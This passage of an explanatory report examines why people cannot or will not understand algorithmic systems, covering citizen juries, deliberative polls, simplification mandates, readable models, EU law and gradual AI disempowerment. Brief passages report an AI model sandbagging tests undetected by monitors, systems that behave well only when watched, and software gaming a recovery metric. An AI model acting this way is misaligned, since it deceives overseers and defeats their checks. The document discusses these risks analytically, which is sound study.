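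The organisers' choices also shaped the result. They told jurors to assume that better explanations would make a system less accurate, although some experts think that often no such trade-off exists. The ICO acknowledges that the juries may have heard too much about accuracy and too little about how systems fail, and that the questions encouraged them to think of the majority who would get correct decisions. Some industry representatives who later discussed the findings doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being misdiagnosed.

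The choice of witnesses may have mattered too. The jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from a stroke charity's support worker, but in the other two cases they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, not from a rejected applicant or an offender. These gaps remained even though an independent panel of three had checked the materials for bias. But the witnesses did not determine the answers, since both juries saw the same evidence about recruitment and voted differently. Manchester's votes split equally between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose the middle one.

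The jurors had an advisory role. Van der Veer and colleagues say the findings informed the guidance, which recommends that organisations consider the setting in which they use AI. That is a real influence on policy, but much less than the city's jury of 51 would have, because that jury would have the power to decide.

### When AI companies ask the questions

More recent exercises have been much larger. A deliberative poll surveys a representative group, gives its members information and time to discuss the subject, and then surveys them again. In October 2023, Meta held one with Stanford University and a research company on the principles that should guide AI chatbots. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2024]* (2024), 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part. A second poll on AI, in October 2024,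 covered how AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users) should behave. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a third, in November 2025, with 503 people from India and the United States. Microsoft, PayPal and other companies joined that one.

The first poll seems to have made people more favourable to the technology. MediaPost's *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People* suggested that advertisers and AI companies could therefore gain by teaching consumers about it. Participants may have lost unfounded fears, or they may have heard more about the benefits than the risks. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) also surveyed a control group that did not deliberate, so the effect of the event can be separated from changes in opinion that would have happened anyway. But the control group can't show whether the information was balanced, because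 its members received none.

Whoever pays for such an event can also influence its questions. One of the two guiding questions in 2025 was "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" That is a reasonable question for a company, but it leads participants to discuss what to build rather than whether to build it. In the city, a jury funded by the software's supplier might spend five days on how to improve the scores and never discuss abolishing them.

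Meta has treated these events as a source of advice. Jennifer Broxmeyer, a governance director at the company, wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) that Meta published the first results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them too. Broxmeyer presents this as openness, and it does let outsiders compare what participants wanted with what Meta later does. But a participant who expects the company to ignore her advice has a very small p, so most of her reason to pay attention has to come from her pay and her interest in the discussion.

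### Free news that hardly anyone read

Cities and companies often respond to public ignorance by publishing more information. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested what happens when people get access to information without any added reason to use it. They recruited about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing, where the government blocks many foreign websites. According to the 2018 draft of the paper, they randomly chose 963 of the 1,476 students who did not already have a tool for getting around the block and gave them one free for 18 months. The tool normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up.

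Only 55 percent of the students who received only access ever switched the tool on, while 86 percent of those who at the same time won a free account with a Chinese video service activated that account within a week. The students with access alone spent almost no time on foreign news sites, even if they regularly used the tool for other things.

Chen and Yang also sent newsletters to about two-thirds of the students with access. For the first two months, the newsletters described blocked news sites and explained that these sites often covered sensitive events differently from Chinese ones. The students hardly reacted. For the next two months, the newsletters contained four quizzes. Each paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find within minutes on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Students who had switched on the tool increased their reading of that site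 to 5.6 minutes a week.

The students kept reading after the quizzes stopped. Over the following year, those who had received the newsletters read the site for about 3.4 more minutes a week than those with access alone, even counting students who never switched on the tool. At the end, 23 percent of the newsletter group paid to keep it. The group also did better on seven questions about recent events that the Chinese media had not reported, answering almost one more correctly. The quizzes were worth at most $10, and the $450 subscription had not produced these effects without them.

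Simple unawareness doesn't seem to explain this. Fewer than 1 percent of the students said they didn't know about censorship, and the first newsletters had told them where to find the missing news. Yang later told the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look", but telling the students where to look was not enough in his own experiment.

The result doesn't quite fit Downs's version of rational ignorance either. If the students had correctly judged that foreign news was not worth their time, they would have stopped reading when the payments ended. The surveys suggest that they had underestimated how much they would learn from it and raised their estimate after trying it. In Downs's terms, they had set d too low, the mistake that Friedman attributes to people who think they already know enough. The result best fits the broader sense of unawareness, because they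 knew there was something to learn but didn't know it was worth learning.

Chen and Yang admit that the students may have formed a habit, or needed a push to set up the tool. Either way, a small temporary payment can sometimes have a lasting effect. The city might pay residents once to look up how the scoring system treats people like them, and some would keep following the subject. But reading a newspaper is easy for a student at a leading university, so the experiment provides no evidence about what people would do with a subject they struggled to understand.

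### Notices and registers

The obvious remedy for someone who has never heard of the scoring system is to tell her about it. A city can notify each person affected or keep a public register, a website that lists the algorithms the city uses.

A notice works best for people who have something at stake. For the claimant who could lose her benefits, studying the system would be well worth the effort, so she doesn't need to be paid, only given a reason to start. One sentence in the letter announcing her inspection could do that. The General Data Protection Regulation, Europe's main data protection law, already requires organisations to tell people about decisions that software makes alone, but a city could argue that this doesn't cover a score that only suggests whom human inspectors should visit.

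Many people will still miss the notice, as happened when Robodebt letters went to old addresses. Business representatives who met the ICO in 2019 thought that few people knew their rights over AI decisions. Some feared that more information would only confuse the public, but one worried that better-informed people would use their rights more often and disrupt organisations' services. If that worry is realistic, notices can lead people to use their rights.

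A register is much less likely to reach someone who doesn't know that the city uses algorithms. She would have no reason to visit the website until she wondered whether the city uses them. Chen and Yang's first newsletters went straight to students' email and phones and still changed almost nothing, so a page that residents have to find for themselves will probably attract even fewer readers.

A register's most useful readers are likely to be journalists, academics and campaigners, whose work gives them a reason to consult it. A good register would at least have shown Lighthouse Reports which cities had a system like Rotterdam's and what they used it for. It makes more sense to judge a register by whether these people can use it than by how many residents have opened it.

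### From 51 jurors to 200,000 residents

Paying a juror for more hours cannot raise her learning ceiling, which is the most she could ever understand. On the learning curve used earlier, five seven-hour days bring her to about 97 percent of that ceiling. If sufficient understanding is 0.6, she reaches that level in the first week as long as her ceiling is at least 0.62. A second week would help only jurors whose ceilings are between 0.60 and 0.62, and a third would help hardly anyone.

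Good teaching can help people more than extra time, because an expert who explains things clearly speeds up learning and may let people who lacked only training understand more than they could have alone. Even so, some of the British jurors suspected that explanations of AI decisions would be too complex for the people receiving them, or would come when those people were in no state to follow them.

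Jurors may not pass on much of what they learn. Chen and Yang found that when a student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, their roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. If each of the city's jurors discussed the scoring system with 20 people and passed on a given fact at the same rate, about 130 more of the city's 200,000 residents would know it. Roommates in Beijing may have been unusually cautious about politics, but even if jurors were five times as successful, more than 99 percent of the city would learn nothing from them.

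This matters less if the jury makes the decision, since 51 informed people are then enough. If it only advises, the other residents need some way to use what it found. The city could send them a single printed page with the jury's verdict and main reasons before the vote. Many would still ignore it. Those who read it would have to trust the jury, and they could reasonably ask who had chosen its witnesses.

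## Requiring systems to be simpler

If jurors still can't judge the scoring system after studying it for a week, the city has to change the system or what it tells people about it. Mandated simplification is a legal duty to make a system, its rules or its explanations simple enough for the people affected to understand. The term covers several measures, some of which leave the system itself as complex as before.

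### Four measures

The invented city could publish more, such as the software's source code. It could explain each decision in plain words, telling a claimant that her two recent moves had raised her score. It could replace the software with something simpler, such as six questions with points for each answer. Or it could slow things down by giving claimants longer to appeal and changing the software less often.

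The measures affect different parts of the learning curve used earlier, M(1 − e^(−T/k)), where M is the most a person can learn, T is the time she has to study, and a larger k means slower learning.

| Measure | Effect on the learning curve | Source of inability it addresses | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing more | Raises M if secrecy was keeping it low | Secrecy | Complexity, lack of training, short deadlines |
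| Explaining in plain words | Lowers k, and may raise M for people without training | Lack of training | The system's own complexity |
| Replacing the system | Raises M and lowers k | Interacting parts, and models that don't work the way people reason | Secrecy, if the city hides the new system too |
| Slowing it down | Raises T | Speed | A ceiling that is too low |

The claimant with a ceiling of 0.61 needs 41 hours of study, or a little over eight weeks at five hours a week. Extending her deadline from six weeks to nine would therefore let her understand the system without any change to the software, but it would not help a claimant with a ceiling of 0.55.

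Publishing more information costs the city little, but is often the least helpful option for claimants. Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a system. A speaker at a workshop run by the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, warned that ineffective disclosures can "overwhelm, confuse, or even distract consumers".

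### Necessary and avoidable complexity

Complexity is avoidable if someone could remove it and the system would still serve its purpose. Australia's Robodebt scheme removed complexity that was necessary. It stopped relying on fortnightly earnings records, which are tedious but which the welfare department needed to calculate debts correctly.

The economist Chioveanu similarly notes that complicated prices may be a harmless by-product of a complicated product or a strategy for weakening competition. It can be hard to tell which from the price list alone. In a talk on privacy policies, Spurlino (2024) points out that simplifying a disclosure first requires a way to measure its complexity. Counting pages isn't enough, because ten separate rules can be easier to follow than three that affect one another. The most direct test of whether complexity is necessary is to build a simpler version and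 see whether it does the job any worse.

### When confusion pays

Companies can have a good reason not to run this test. Suppose four banks sell the same loan to 1,000 customers. Each loan costs a bank £100 to provide, and each customer would pay up to £150. If all the customers can compare prices, a bank that charges more than its rivals loses all its customers, so competition pushes the price towards £100 and profits towards zero.

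Now suppose that complicated fees stop 400 of the customers from comparing banks, so they choose one at random. Each bank gets 100 of them and can earn £5,000 by charging £150, even if it sells to no one else. If a bank cut its price to win all 600 well-informed customers too, it would have to charge its 700 customers at least £107.14 to earn the same amount. No bank has a reason to charge less than that, so even customers who understand the fees pay more than they would if everyone understood them.

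*Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets* (Carlin, 2009) models how firms choose how complicated to make their prices. Complexity prevents some consumers from learning what the market charges, which gives firms more power over prices. The model can explain why prices for financial products stay above cost even when there are many sellers, and why they may rise when more enter.

Online shops provide some evidence that real firms do this. *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (Ellison and Ellison, 2009) studied retailers whose customers used a price search engine. Easy comparison made demand for some products extremely sensitive to price. The retailers responded with practices that made searching harder or limited the harm it did them, and demand for other products was much less sensitive as a result. One such practice, which Ellison describes in *Add-ons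 as an Obfuscation Strategy on the Internet*, is to advertise a cheap item and make money on extras.

The effect is less certain in the laboratory. *Price complexity and buyer confusion in markets* reports an experiment in which sellers of identical goods chose a price and split it into one, two or three parts. When simulated buyers behaved as Carlin assumes, sellers who charged more chose complicated prices more often. The evidence for this was weaker when the buyers were people. Gaudeul and Sugden (2009), in *Spurious complexity and common standards in markets for consumer goods*, suggest one reason why confusing buyers may not always be profitable. Buyers often consider only the offers that are easiest to compare, so a firm with confusing prices may lose them.

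A welfare claimant has no such protection because she can't take her claim to another city. Paying her to study the system may not help much either if the office benefits from her confusion. The office could respond by adding more rules and longer letters, and she would then have to be paid more to understand the system. Robodebt's staff weren't selling anything, but they saved themselves calls by leaving a telephone number out of its letters.

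### Who makes a system unreadable?

Kroll argues that inscrutability comes from the people who control a system. Somebody decided that the software was good enough for its purpose and must have had reasons. Others can examine those reasons by asking what the designers wanted, which alternatives they rejected and how they tested the result. They can also compare the system's inputs with its outputs. If the people in control never asked these questions, Kroll calls the result malpractice.

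This fits Rotterdam well, since the city had a script for testing its model for bias but never ran it. Kroll also mentions aviation, where engineers can guarantee important properties of very complex systems because they designed the systems with those guarantees in mind. But he is arguing mainly about a system's purpose and effects, and a city could know both and still be unable to tell a claimant why the software picked her.

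The argument is less convincing for the newest language models. Companies judge whether a model is fit for use largely by its test results, and OpenAI's Astra could deliberately do badly in some tests without the monitors noticing. Its developers can't settle whether it is fit for use by checking their design, because training determined most of the numbers inside the model.

Other computer scientists think some tasks need models nobody can read. In 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked people to imagine having cancer and choosing between two surgeons. An AI surgeon cures 90 percent of patients but can't explain how it works, while a human surgeon cures 80 percent. Most of the British jurors faced a similar choice and preferred the more accurate system for diagnosing strokes. But the example assumes that the 90 percent figure is reliable and that no readable system could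 match it.

### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that decision-makers should use models people can understand, instead of adding explanations to models they can't. She thinks this rarely reduces accuracy when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or income. For many such problems, many different models predict about equally well, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple.

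Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its questionnaire has 137 items. Rudin compares COMPAS with a rule that her research group's software found in data from Broward County, Florida. The rule predicts a new arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. The rule is about as accurate as COMPAS.

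An independent study, *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018), supports the example. It found that a formula using only age and previous convictions was right about 67 percent of the time on the Broward data, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. Both figures are low, though, because whether someone will be arrested again depends on many things that no questionnaire records. A more complicated model can't make up for that missing information. The case is therefore strong evidence about noisy social predictions, but weak evidence about tasks where a good model is nearly always right.

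A rule can be readable and still be unfair. Kroll describes an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. He attributes the difference to unequal arrest rates and the requirement that a score mean the same thing for everybody. A rule that counts previous offences would probably have a similar problem, but a defendant could see what it counted and object.

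Rudin also gives an example from lending. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked teams to build a black box that predicted whether borrowers would repay, and then to explain it. Her team submitted a readable model instead and reported that it was about as accurate as the best black boxes. This is a better test than COMPAS because the competitors could use the strongest methods they knew.

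Her image example is less persuasive. She describes a neural network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training pictures, so that its explanation amounts to "this head looks like that one." Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* that ordinary image compression could change which parts the network treated as similar, even when people would see no reason for the change. A person could therefore read the explanation and still not know what the network was comparing.

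More recent evidence supports Rudin's view for data in tables. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of readable model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets, using 68,500 model runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. The readable models draw a separate curve for each fact, such as income or age, and add up the results, so a person can see how each fact affects the total.

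Still, readable models don't always perform best. In *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model*, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) trained a large neural network on millions of artificial tables. It outperformed the leading earlier methods on real tables with up to 10,000 rows. Most of those methods were also hard to read, so the result doesn't show how far behind the best readable models are, but the gap may be growing.

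For language, simplicity requires much more computing. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI describe forcing most of the connections in small language models to zero. This made it easier to trace how the models did simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the right mark. The researchers estimate that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability. They had not managed to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of connections, while leading models have many billions.

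Choosing whom a city should inspect is much more like the lending case than the language case. Rotterdam's 500 decision trees performed only 50 percent better than random selection, and a readable model could probably have done as well.

### Do simpler words and models help?

A simpler system or letter is only useful if it helps people understand it or make better decisions. The strongest evidence that simplicity can help comes from American taxes. About a quarter of the people entitled to the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-income workers, don't claim it. In *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, Bhargava and Manoli (2015) worked with the tax office to send new letters to 35,050 Californians who had filed a tax return, seemed to qualify and had not replied to a first reminder. To claim, recipients only had to sign a short worksheet and post it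 in a stamped envelope.

| Mailing | Share who claimed |
|---|---|
| Dense letter and longer worksheet | 14% |
| Simple letter and shorter worksheet | 23% |
| Simple letter that also showed how much they might receive | 31% |

The dense letter ran to two pages and repeated the eligibility rules from the worksheet. The longer worksheet included questions about requirements that the recipients already met, according to the tax office's records. This complexity was avoidable. The dense letter alone reduced claims by 6 percentage points, and the longer worksheet alone reduced them by 4.

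More information sometimes reduced claims. Adding a page that explained the credit, with a diagram and a list of myths, lowered them by about 4 percentage points. Promising that honest mistakes would bring no penalty made no difference.

These results are hard to explain as a weighing of costs and benefits. The people who claimed received $511 on average, and people in an accompanying survey expected the worksheet to take about 15 minutes. Survey respondents who saw the dense letter read it less carefully and were 18 percentage points less likely to answer a question about it correctly, but they were not willing to pay significantly more for help with the form. The extra text seems to have put them off without changing their estimate of the work involved. Many recipients may also have doubted that they qualified. Among parents, a letter mentioning a possible $3,043 raised claims by 13 points,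 while letters mentioning larger amounts raised them by only 4 to 6. Bhargava and Manoli suggest that people may have thought they would already have heard of such a large benefit if it were meant for them.

A test of privacy notices found the opposite. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested the techniques that lawmakers and interest groups recommend, such as clear titles, concrete examples and readable type, as well as boxes warning of unexpected terms. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, they invented an online survey about risky sexual behaviour, supposedly to help develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Respondents saw one of six versions of the same privacy policy, ranging from one that used every recommended technique to one that used none, while a control group saw a blank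 screen.

The policy contained an alarming statement that the researchers would sell the data and give it to insurance companies. But people who were shown the clearer versions did not understand their rights any better or reveal less about themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016) quotes the conclusion that "none of the simplification techniques help inform respondents or affect their behavior". Respondents were satisfied with the policy, including those who had seen the blank screen.

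Ben-Shahar had already published a book arguing that mandatory disclosure fails, so he and Chilton circulated a draft of the paper before they had any data, to guard against the suspicion that he had found the result he wanted. Ben-Shahar (2017) later told Congress that simplified disclosure had been "tried for decades and failed", and advised it to look for other kinds of regulation.

That goes further than the evidence. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer understanding of contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), a guide for businesses, lists simpler language and shorter terms among techniques with mixed evidence, and emoji and expandable summaries among those with little or no evidence. The tax letters also show that simplification can work when the reader has something to gain and one easy step to take. Someone in the middle of a survey has little to gain from reading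 its privacy policy, however clear it is. In the team's review of earlier studies, estimates of how many people open such policies range from under 1 percent to about 20 percent.

Reading closely may not be enough either. The Law School also describes an experiment in which 1,441 American users read vague or explicit extracts from Facebook's or Google's privacy policies. Evidence suggested that they read the extracts carefully, but the explicit wording did not change what they thought they had agreed to. Many found the practices highly intrusive but still assumed they had authorised them.

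Simplifying the model itself had a more surprising effect. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about a flat, and people either saw its formula or did not. The two-fact model was almost as accurate, so most of the eight-fact model's complexity was avoidable.

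In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the short formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so in this sense they understood it. But on ordinary flats they followed the model's advice no more closely than people who saw eight facts and no formula, though on average people would have done better by accepting it.

The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra ones raised its prediction by $700,000. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The result was the same in a second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole country.

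Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the unusual flat. In the third experiment, participants first wrote down their own estimates for all the flats, and seeing the formula then did no harm. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a red warning that the flat was unusual. The warning improved their estimates, and the difference between those who saw the formula and those who didn't essentially disappeared.

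Anyone can see that a one-bedroom flat doesn't need three bathrooms, so these people had the knowledge to spot the mistake. But they earned the same fee however good their estimates were, so they had little reason to look closely. A readable model may therefore help only if someone has a reason to read it. The highlighted routes in the maze experiments worked better because they showed people exactly where the mistake was.

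### What European law requires

The EU's rules mostly require explanations. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22). The case arose after a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check.

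The court held that the customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles the company actually applied to the customer's data to get the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. It may be enough to tell people how much different data about them would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides what the person may see.

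This standard suits a claimant who wants to fight a decision, but the city could still argue that its score is only a suggestion about whom inspectors should visit. The court had already made this defence harder in December 2023, in the Schufa case (C-634/21). It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if others draw strongly on it when making their decisions.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, which include many used to decide who gets public benefits. Article 13 requires suppliers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the results, and to provide clear instructions. Suppliers owe this duty to the welfare office, not the claimant. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's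 main elements. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties through an amending law, the Omnibus. Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as welfare and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay doesn't seem to cover Article 86 directly, because that article is in a different chapter, which was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But Article 86 refers to high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk were also postponed. A claimant who relied on it before December 2027 might therefore be told that no system yet counts as high-risk. The postponement doesn't affect her rights under the data protection law.

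None of these rules requires a city to replace a complex model with a simple one. A supplier could satisfy Article 13 with either a readable model or a good manual for an unreadable one.

### Trading halts

Financial regulators require systems to slow down. During the Flash Crash, a five-second pause was enough for prices to begin recovering. Under rules US regulators adopted afterwards, trading in a share stops for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted range for 15 seconds. A 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 index stops the whole stock market for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020.

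A fifteen-minute trading halt helps because traders can use it to check for news, switch off a faulty program and look for buyers, which are all much easier than understanding the market. Fifteen minutes is far too short to understand a crash that took investigators five months to explain.

A badly designed trading halt can cause the panic it is meant to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. Many investors seem to have hurried to sell before trading stopped. On 7 January trading lasted less than half an hour, and the authorities suspended the rule that evening.

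The city could use the same idea with less risk of a panic. It might wait nine weeks after notifying a claimant before stopping her benefits, and change its software only four times a year. On the learning curve, a resident with a ceiling of 1 who studies five hours a week needs about two weeks to understand a new version, so she would have most of each quarter to use what she had learned. The drawback is that improvements would also have to wait. If the city discovered that its software was treating part-time workers unfairly, it should be allowed to switch the software off immediately.

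### False simplicity and the cost of going first

The main objection to simplification is that a simple account of a complex system may be false. Suppose the software flags anyone who lives alone or has recently moved, and a claimant has done both. The city truthfully tells her that she would still have been flagged if she had not moved, and also if she had not lived alone. She could easily conclude that neither fact mattered, although together they were the whole reason she was flagged. Explaining a decision by changing one fact at a time, which the Court of Justice suggests may be enough, can mislead people when facts interact.

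Rudin herself raises this objection to explanations of black boxes. If a simple explanation agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, it is wrong in about one case in ten, and the claimant can't tell whether hers is one of them. If it always agreed, the city could use the explanation instead of the model. Kroll adds that wrong answers come with explanations too, and an explanation can make a wrong answer more believable.

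Replacing the model avoids this problem because the six questions and their points become the actual method. They can still be wrong about a claimant, as Robodebt's averaging often was. But the mistake in Robodebt was simple enough for recipients and welfare charities to find within months. A false explanation of a complicated model might have kept them arguing about the wrong thing for much longer.

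Simplifying also costs the most for the company that does it first. One of the four banks could replace its confusing fees with a single clear price of £110. It would then earn £10 per customer instead of £50 and need 500 customers, half the market, to make the same £5,000. A clear price would also be easy for rivals to see and undercut by charging £109. A company selling risk scores has a further problem, because customers don't need to buy a rule simple enough to fit on a card.

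Slowing down can also fail to protect anyone if others do not slow down too. During the Flash Crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in many shares while other exchanges did not. Some traders complained that this merely sent orders to places with fewer buyers. The later halts apply to all American exchanges at once, so orders are not diverted from one exchange to another and no exchange is disadvantaged by stopping first. An AI company that gave up a powerful but unreadable design would face the same difficulty if its competitors kept theirs, and a rule in one country would not bind companies elsewhere.

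Rudin also makes a proposal that is less demanding for suppliers. Anyone selling a black box for important decisions would have to report how accurate the best readable alternative is. A city could then see, for example, that choosing the readable system would mean one fewer correct prediction in a hundred, and decide whether that was worth it for a system whose decisions residents could challenge. The supplier would have little reason to look hard for a good alternative, so the city would be wise to ask someone else to build it.

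## Which explanation fits the worry about disempowerment

The invented city's scoring system is one program in one welfare office, and the council could switch it off tomorrow. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a much wider change, in which AI does most of the work in companies, government and culture, so people gradually lose their influence over all three, even if nobody intends this. They assume in some parts of their argument that people won't be able to understand what these systems do, and in others that people will have no reason to learn. The most important part of the argument hardly depends on whether people understand the systems.

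### Sorting the claims

| Claim | Who is affected | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| People may be unable to oversee AI labour because it is too fast, large and complex | Managers and regulators | Inability |
| Markets may become too quick and complex for informed decisions | Investors, consumers and regulators | Inability |
| AI may write and interpret laws that people can't follow without AI | Citizens | Inability |
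| People and firms stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace | Workers and employers | Rational ignorance |
| Economic growth may hide the loss of influence | The public | Unawareness |
| A state that no longer needs people's taxes, work or soldiers has less reason to serve them | Everyone | None of the three |

Kulveit and colleagues write that AI labour will probably be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee". Size differs from speed and complexity because a government can deal with it by hiring more people or checking a sample.

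Suppose the city's software makes a million decisions a year and an inspector needs half an hour to check one. Checking them all would take about 310 full-time inspectors. One inspector could check a random sample of 1,000 in less than four months and estimate the error rate to within about 3 percentage points. But if one decision in 10,000 is disastrous, there is a 90 percent chance that the sample will contain none of the disastrous ones. The number of decisions is therefore mainly a problem of cost when mistakes are common, but a real obstacle to finding rare and serious ones. In both cases, the inspector has to be able to recognise a mistake when she sees it.

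The claim about law is really about specialists. Most citizens already need a lawyer to deal with a complicated case, and they can tolerate this because other lawyers and judges can check their lawyer's advice. AI-written law would be much more worrying if the lawyers and judges couldn't follow it either. Kulveit and colleagues present the claim as a possibility in their more extreme scenarios, without evidence on how likely it is.

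Their claim about skills, which they call anticipatory disinvestment, needs no assumption about what people can understand. Suppose a course in auditing software costs £10,000 and raises a worker's pay by £2,000 a year for 20 years, or £40,000 in all. If she thinks there is a 25 percent chance each year that AI will take over the work, she can expect about four years of higher pay, worth £8,000, so the course is no longer worth its cost. Like Downs's voter, who has little reason to learn because her vote hardly ever decides anything, she is rationally ignorant, but her reason is that the knowledge may soon lose its value. If many workers skip the course, employers run short of auditors and have more reason to buy the AI. The expectation can therefore help bring about the change, even if it was too pessimistic at first.

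Unawareness is part of the explanation because the economy and the state have always depended on people, and Kulveit and colleagues think it is hard to see how much this protects people when nobody has lived without it. Someone whose income is rising and whose hospital works well may not notice that she has less influence than before.

Their paper also draws on and quotes an earlier scenario, *What failure looks like* (2019), in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure", and that this could lead to a "slow-rolling catastrophe". In the city, the welfare office might reward its software for the amount of money it recovers. The software could then learn to pick claimants who pay without arguing, whether or not they owe anything. The total recovered would rise every year, and a resident who saw only that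 total would think the system was improving.

Someone with enough time could discover this by counting how many of the debts were false, so in this form the problem is a lack of attention. It becomes an inability to understand if the software can satisfy new measures faster than people can invent them. Christiano also fears that training will produce "greedy" patterns that try to expand their influence and eventually cause sudden breakdowns. These would be harder to find than a bad measure, since a system that benefits from looking harmless may behave well whenever people test it.

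### The proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track how much influence people still have, for example by measuring AI's share of national income and the complexity of new laws. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and making democratic processes faster and more representative. They also call for research into how a whole society of people and AI systems could keep serving human interests.

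Two of their proposals resemble the remedies for ignorance and inability. Governments could mandate simplification on a very large scale by requiring AI systems or their outputs to meet "high levels of human understandability", so that people can still navigate law, science and public institutions themselves. Governments could also tax AI revenue and use some of the money to subsidise human participation in important sectors, which would include paying people for their attention if their job was to study the systems.

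Another idea is to give people AI delegates that argue for their interests and can keep up with other AI systems. A delegate could help a claimant who cannot understand the welfare office's software. But she would have to judge whether the delegate was serving her, and she might be no better at that than at judging the software.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that the incentive to evade a limit grows with the value of the activity it prevents. They are discussing restrictions on AI's influence, but the point applies equally to a duty to make systems understandable. Suppose a readable system costs a company £200,000 a year more than an unreadable one. The fine for using the unreadable one is £1 million, and inspectors have a one in ten chance of catching the company each year. The expected fine is £100,000 a year, so a company that cares only about money would break the law. If the readable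 system cost only £20,000 a year more, the company would comply.

The duty is therefore easiest to enforce where the complexity is avoidable, as it probably was in Rotterdam, and hardest where unreadable systems do much better work. Those are the systems that would replace people. Countries face the same temptation as companies. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

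### How ignorance can turn into inability

A person who has good reason not to learn something about a system this year may find it harder to learn later. She forgets what she knew, the people who could have taught her retire, and the system changes.

In the invented city, a resident with a learning ceiling of 1 needs about nine hours to understand the scoring system well enough to object with reasons. Suppose the time needed rises by 15 percent a year because residents get out of practice and the welfare office keeps adding rules. A claimant with six weeks to appeal can study for 30 hours. She would need 28 hours after eight years and 32 after nine, so by the ninth year she could no longer prepare in time. As a voter she had only a tenth of a penny to gain from studying in any of those years, so she made no mistake by putting it off, but now she can't understand the system when she needs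 to.

At this stage, a few more days before the appeal would solve her problem. The damage would be much harder to undo if the ceiling on what she can understand also fell. That could happen if the office replaced its software with something nobody can read, or if the last people able to explain the software left.

Specialists may be at greater risk than citizens because they learn much of what they know by doing routine work. A programmer who can spot a subtle mistake in AI-written code has usually made and corrected many like it. If AI takes over the routine work, her company may save money every year but have nobody with her skill to replace her when she retires.

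Ignorance also changes how organisations design their systems. Officials who expect a journalist or a well-prepared claimant to question a rule have a reason to keep it simple enough to defend. Without such people, rules are easier to add than to remove. Ignorance can also reinforce itself, because confusion becomes more profitable as more people give up trying to understand, which gives sellers more reason to create it. In the market with four banks and 1,000 borrowers, the lowest price that any bank has reason to charge rises from about £107 to £125 if the number of borrowers who can't compare prices doubles from 400 to 800.

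### Does AI assistance weaken skills?

Several recent experiments test part of this path. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools that none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

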